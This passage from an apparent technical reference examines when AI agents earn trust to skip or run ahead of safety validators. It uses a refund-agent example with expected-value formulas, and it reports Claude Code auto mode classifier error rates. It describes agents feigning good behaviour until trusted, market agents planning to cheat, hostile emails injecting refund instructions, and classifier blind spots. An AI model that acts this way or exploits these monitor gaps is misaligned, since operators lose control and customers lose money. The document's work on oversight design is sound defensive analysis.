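The samples were small, with 5 runs per model for the reliable teammate and 10 for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple. Even so, a language model used as a validator may start checking a reliable agent less carefully if it remembers its earlier verdicts, without anyone deciding that it should. Withholding that memory would avoid the problem, since the versions without memory kept checking.

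### What can make a good record misleading

The calculation of 300 clean passes assumes that the passes are independent. Suppose 300 accepted refunds consist of 30 groups of ten nearly identical requests. If the agent handles one request in a group correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so the record counts as closer to 30 passes than 300. With 30 passes, the shop can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 9%. Successes at other kinds of work may count for even less. For example, a thousand correct order lookups are weak evidence that the agent will handle refunds correctly. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports that safety checks designed for one field, such as medicine or finance, allowed 25% to 35% more harm when applied to another.

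The record also has to count real successes, because an acceptance shows only that the validator found nothing wrong. *MiniRep* (2026) describes a related problem in debates between agents, where an attacker can fake a consensus and produce an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong. With human reviewers, a low rate of corrections may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) therefore recommends planting test cases. For example, a shop could include one obviously invalid refund in every 50 and see whether the supervisor rejects it. In the paper's design, an agent gains autonomy only when the evidence supports it and a person approves, but loses it automatically when quality falls.

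An agent's track record may no longer apply after a model update, because the updated agent may behave differently. Fareed returns every step that uses a new model version to shadow mode for 24 hours. For a rare action, a day may yield only a handful of trials, so requiring a minimum number of trials would be safer than a fixed time. A new prompt or a changed tool can also alter behavior, so it should trigger the same return to shadow mode.

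Somebody also has to keep checking trusted actions, or the record stops growing and nobody notices when the agent gets worse. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) includes a trust level at which the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of its work. Fareed's default is to audit 1% of the early results that the system has kept. At that rate, the audit finds an average of one in every 100 failures, however rare failures are. Collecting 300 new audited passes would take 30,000 actions.

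Parallel checks avoid this problem. If the validator still checks every trusted refund while the refund runs, the agent saves as much time as it would by skipping the check, each refund adds to the record, and the validator finds the first failure within seconds. Dropping the check would save only the cost of running it.

The assumption that failures occur by chance is the hardest to defend, because an attacker can choose when they happen. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes "trust camouflage", in which an agent behaves well until others trust it and then attacks. Language models can plan this without being told to. In a simulated online market where only reputation kept sellers honest, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every seller agent planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it.

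An honest agent is vulnerable too. It might issue 300 correct refunds and then read an email with hidden instructions to refund $5,000. Its record covers only ordinary emails, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a hostile one. *To trust or not to trust* argues for judging each message as well as the agent's history. Fixed limits also help. *The Agentic Company OS* requires approval for refunds above a set amount, regardless of the agent's record.

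Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for checking each action as well as the agent's track record. When they relied only on the agent's stated confidence, corrected for its past accuracy, harmful actions fell only slightly. Adding checks of each action, such as whether its sources existed and were current, cut harmful actions to 10–13% of the original number.

### How much trust to withdraw

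After a failure, such as the shop's agent sending a refund to the wrong person, the operator has to decide what else the failure casts doubt on.

| Cause | What should lose trust | What can probably keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges refund claims | That agent's refunds | Its order lookups |
| An update to the payment program mixes up accounts | The payment program, for every agent that uses it | Other tools |
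| A customer's email took control of the agent | Everything the agent does in that run | Runs that never read the email |
| A new model version confuses similar names | Every agent that uses that version | Agents on the old version |

Several designs withdraw trust from one kind of action at a time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks. Too many failures in one category of incident demote an agent for that category only, and repeated overrides by staff trigger a review. In *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), the system rejects a set of skills that has a low score, and it can block an agent entirely if the agent's running average across its history is low.

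Narrow records limit the disruption after a failure, but they take longer to build. If an agent has 20 kinds of action and each needs 300 clean passes, it needs 6,000 in total, and some rare actions may never qualify. The agent should keep waiting for the check before taking those actions. Counting passes from more common actions toward the rare ones would bring back the problem of the thousand order lookups.

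The cause is often unclear at first. The shop could then make all of the agent's actions with side effects, and every other agent's use of the payment program, wait for their checks. It could restore trust as it rules out causes. Withdrawing more trust than necessary adds some waiting time.

Withdrawing an agent's trusted status restricts its future actions but does not deal with work already under way. The agent may have one refund running, two emails in a queue and a second agent working on its behalf. The system must get a stop order to the running refund and check the queued emails again. For the second agent, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao offer a useful model. In their sample policy, a payment permission lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. If an agent passes a permission on, the software checks every link in the chain for revocation before it allows a call.

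The shop also has to review refunds that have already gone through, because the one it caught may not have been the first mistake. If the validator checked every refund in parallel, the shop can start with those results. If it audited only 1% of them, about 100 refunds went unexamined between audits, and one correct refund in the sample doesn't show that the ones before it were correct.

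## Weighing seconds saved against expected harm

A good track record makes it less likely that the agent's next refund is wrong, but the shop still has to decide whether saving a few seconds is worth the remaining risk. It can compare the two in dollars by calculating the expected value, which means multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability and adding up the results.

### What Fareed's rule prices

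Fareed uses this kind of calculation to decide whether to start a step on a guessed input. The expected value of an early start is

EV = P × L_value − (1 − P) × C_spec

and the system starts early if EV is at least (1 − α) × C_spec. The example values come from a step that researches a topic before the previous step has finished choosing it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chance that the early result is usable | 0.733 |
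| L | Seconds saved if it is | 5 |
| λ | Dollar value of one second | $0.01 |
| L_value | L × λ, the value of the time saved | $0.05 |
| C_spec | Price of the text the model reads and writes in the early run | $0.0165 |
| α | The operator's preference, from 0 (save money) to 1 (save time) | 0.5 |

The expected value is 0.733 × $0.05 − 0.267 × $0.0165, or about 3.2 cents. This is above the 0.8-cent threshold, so the system starts early. A successful early run adds no cost, because the operator would have paid for that step anyway.

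Rearranging the rule gives the lowest acceptable chance of success:

P ≥ (2 − α) × C_spec / (L_value + C_spec)

In this example the threshold is 25% for an operator who cares only about time, 37% at α = 0.5 and 50% for one who cares mainly about money. An operator should calculate it from the rule, because a shortcut formula in Fareed's appendix gives 19% in a case where the rule gives 26%. Fareed tested the rule only on synthetic data.

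A 37% chance of success is a reasonable standard here because a failure wastes less than two cents of computing. It would be far too low for refunds, and the rule has no term for a payment to the wrong customer. Zhu's position paper, which Fareed mentions, includes a "risk cost" in a general equation for agents' spending but gives no method for calculating it.

### Adding harm to the calculation

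The following extension is this reference's own, not Fareed's. It compares acting early with waiting for the same validator. The validator misses some bad actions even when the agent waits, so only the extra harm from acting early counts.

| Action | Verdict | Extra cost of acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Accepted | None |
| Good | Wrongly rejected | Reversing the action |
| Bad | Wrongly accepted | None, because the harm happens either way |
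| Bad | Rejected too late | The full loss |
| Bad | Rejected in time | Reversing the action |

The net gain from acting early is approximately

tλ − p·d·q·H − (1 − p)·f·R

where

- t is the number of seconds saved and λ is the value of each
- p is the chance that the action is bad (Fareed's capital P is a chance of success)
- d is the chance that the validator catches a bad action
- q is the chance that the harm is done and irreparable by then
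- H is the loss in that case
- f is the chance that the validator rejects a good action
- R is the cost of reversing an action

The formula leaves out the last row of the table, the term p·d·(1 − q)·R for reversing bad actions caught in time. It also leaves out discarded computation, which is usually tiny by comparison and is already covered by Fareed's rule.

The term d makes acting early less attractive as the validator improves. Waiting for a validator that catches nothing provides no protection, so an agent loses none by acting early. The more the validator catches, the more protection the agent gives up by acting before it finishes.

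### Break-even for a refund

Suppose issuing a refund before the validator finishes saves 2 seconds of someone's time at $100 an hour, or $0.0278 a second. Suppose also that one refund in 1,000 is bad, the validator catches 90% of the bad ones, and half of those it catches can't be recovered by the time it does. Reversing a refund costs $1. The validator wrongly rejects 0.4% of good actions, which is the rate for Claude Code's classifier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

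The time saved is worth 5.56 cents, and reversing good refunds costs an average of 0.40 cents. The remaining 5.16 cents has to cover the expected harm, which is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5 × H. The break-even loss is therefore

H = $0.0516 / 0.00045 ≈ $115

For a $40 refund, the time saved by acting before the check finishes is worth well over the expected harm. Over 1,000 such refunds, acting early would save about $56 worth of time, lose $18 in bad refunds and cost $4 in reversals, for a net gain of about $34.

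Suppose the agent has read a hostile email that raises p to 0.1. The break-even loss falls to about $1.15, and acting early on a $40 refund causes an average of $1.80 in harm and saves less than 6 cents of time. Including the cost of reversing bad refunds that are caught in time would lower the break-even loss further, to about 15 cents. In the first case, including that cost changes the break-even loss by only a dollar.

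The break-even also depends on the value of time. At $0.01 a second, the figure in Fareed's example, the ordinary break-even falls from $115 to $36, so the $40 refund no longer passes. Fareed suggests basing the value on a wage, the worth of the finished task, the cost of missing a deadline or the operator's own judgment. A rate of $100 an hour is reasonable if a skilled employee is waiting for the agent, but not if the agent is working overnight with nobody waiting.

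### Expected value against absolute bans

The $40 refund passes the first calculation, but under Fareed's admissibility test it can't start early, whatever its expected value. Fareed calls the test "a hard precondition, not a tuning knob" because the rule is correct only if a failure wastes only computing. The extension includes the harm that the rule leaves out, so that reason for the ban no longer applies if the operator can estimate the harm.

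A ban on acting before the check finishes wastes time when it delays work that would have caused little harm. It treats a $40 refund and a $40,000 transfer alike because rerunning the step can't undo either one. The shop already accepts some losses from bad refunds, since its validator misses one in ten of them. Refusing any additional loss, even when the time saved is worth more, is hard to justify on financial grounds alone.

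But a favorable average can hide a risk of ruin. Suppose an action has a one in 10 million chance of exposing customers' payment details, which would cost the shop $1 million. With the same values of d and q, the expected harm is 4.5 cents per action, so acting early just passes. Over a million such actions, the shop would gain about $52,000 in time after paying for reversals, but face a 4.4% chance of losing $1 million. A large company might accept that risk, but a small shop that would go bankrupt should not.

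The shop is also unlikely to know that the chance is one in 10 million. It would need about 3,000 clean refunds to support even the figure of one bad refund in 1,000. The 300 clean refunds described earlier support only a failure rate below 1%. At 1%, the break-even loss is about $11, which is less than the $40 refund.

A single average also hides differences between situations. If 1% of refunds follow a hostile email and have a 10% chance of being bad, while the rest have a 0.1% chance, the overall rate is about 0.2%. The break-even loss at that rate is $58, so a rule based on the average would let every $40 refund run early, including those that follow hostile emails.

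Someone who favors expected value can answer these objections by using a cautious upper estimate of p, estimating p separately after the agent reads outside content, and setting a firm cap on losses. Fareed's optional lower bound on the chance of success is a similar precaution.

These precautions bring the calculation much closer to a ban. With an upper estimate of 1%, any irreversible action that could lose more than $11 has to wait. The two approaches still differ mostly on small, capped losses, where the argument for using expected value is stronger. For losses that have no cap or that the shop could not survive, the ban is safer, because a small error in p could reverse the result.

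The formula can also overstate the value of the time lost to the ban. If the software holds the refund until the check finishes, the agent can often continue with other work. Acting early then saves two seconds of the customer's time rather than an employee's, and few shops would value the customer's time at $100 an hour.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code reduces waiting without letting the agent act before a safety check finishes. In auto mode, a classifier handles most of the approvals that users would otherwise give by hand, and any action it has to review waits for its verdict.

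Many actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software decides in this order:

1. The user's own rules allow, forbid or ask about an action. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder run without review. Exceptions include edits to sensitive settings files and the first read outside the folder, which prompts the user.
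3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

The second step resembles the gates based on side effects described earlier. Anthropic exempts edits within a project because developers can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions. But an edit can do something the user never authorized. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarizes an outside test in which permissions were ambiguous and agents often edited files when the expected command-line tool was missing. Such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something, and the test counted them as misses.

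The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding. In the original design, both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps hostile web pages away from the classifier.

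Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorized, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for unauthorized actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

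An agent that acts early would have to reverse every good action that the first stage wrongly rejects. At $1 per reversal, a false-rejection rate of 8.5% costs an average of 8.5 cents per good action, more than the 5.6 cents of time saved in the refund example. An agent that waits for the check has nothing to reverse when it is blocked. It receives the reason for the block and usually finds another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

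In newer tests that Anthropic reported in August, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same set. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users.

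In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of that gap.

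These results put the validator's catch rate at about 83% to 94%, depending on the test. Replacing 90% with 83% puts the refund's break-even at about $124, and replacing it with 94% puts it at about $110. An error in p would change the break-even far more.

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Later versions made it the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

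In auto mode, Anthropic lets operators write "hard" rules, which block an action even if the user asks for it, and "soft" rules, which an explicit request from the user can override. By default, a hard rule blocks the agent from leaking data. Overwriting a project's shared history falls under a soft rule, so the agent may do it only if the user specifically asks.

Some users set their own limits on auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when working on live systems. He weighs the time saved against the likely mistakes and "how catastrophic that would be", an informal expected-value calculation. A manager at Garner Health instead has a fixed rule that auto mode may not approve messages to other people.

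### How cheaper checks weaken the case

A faster check leaves less time to save. The table keeps the other values from the refund example and changes only the wait.

| Wait for the verdict | Value of the time saved | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $8.33 | about $18,500 |
| 5 seconds | 13.9 cents | $300 |
| 2 seconds | 5.6 cents | $115 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.4 cents | $22 |
| 0.15 seconds | 0.4 cents | $0.38 |

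If the safety check takes half a second, the agent should wait for it to finish before issuing the $40 refund. If the check takes less than about 0.14 seconds, acting early loses money even when no action does harm, because reversing good actions costs more than the time saved is worth.

Two-stage checking can bring the average wait into this range. Suppose the first stage takes 0.2 seconds and flags 8.5% of ordinary actions for the second, which takes 4 seconds. The average wait is 0.2 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.54 seconds, and the break-even loss is about $24. Reasoning about every action would make the average wait 4 seconds.

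These timings are only illustrative. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the possible effect on latency only as "small". A separate classifier request adds a trip to the server before the action runs. According to claudekit, version 2.1.160 later sped up responses by cutting back reasoning about routine actions. Newer versions can also avoid the separate request by having the server review actions as part of the agent's own model requests.

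Making an agent wait for a safety check can also interrupt its work if the check fails. When the server reviews a session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. Under a change Anthropic listed on November 6, some sessions with telemetry turned off no longer fall back on the built-in classifier when the server cannot check a call, and the software instead asks the user or denies the call. An operator comparing the two approaches should count these interruptions as well as the average delay.

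Replacing human reviewers with a classifier has probably saved more time than letting agents act before the check finishes could save now. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Once a check takes a second instead of several minutes, many operators can accept the remaining delay.

A faster check also reduces harm that grows with time, such as a script deleting accounts one by one. If the wait falls from 2 seconds to 1 and the chance of irreparable harm falls from 50% to 25%, the break-even loss is about $106, close to the original $115. If the harm is instant, as when an agent sends an email, the chance stays at 50% and the break-even loss drops to about $53.

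A slow human review leaves more time for harm. The $18,500 break-even in the table applies if half of the rejected bad actions can still be undone after five minutes. If none can, the break-even falls to about $9,300.
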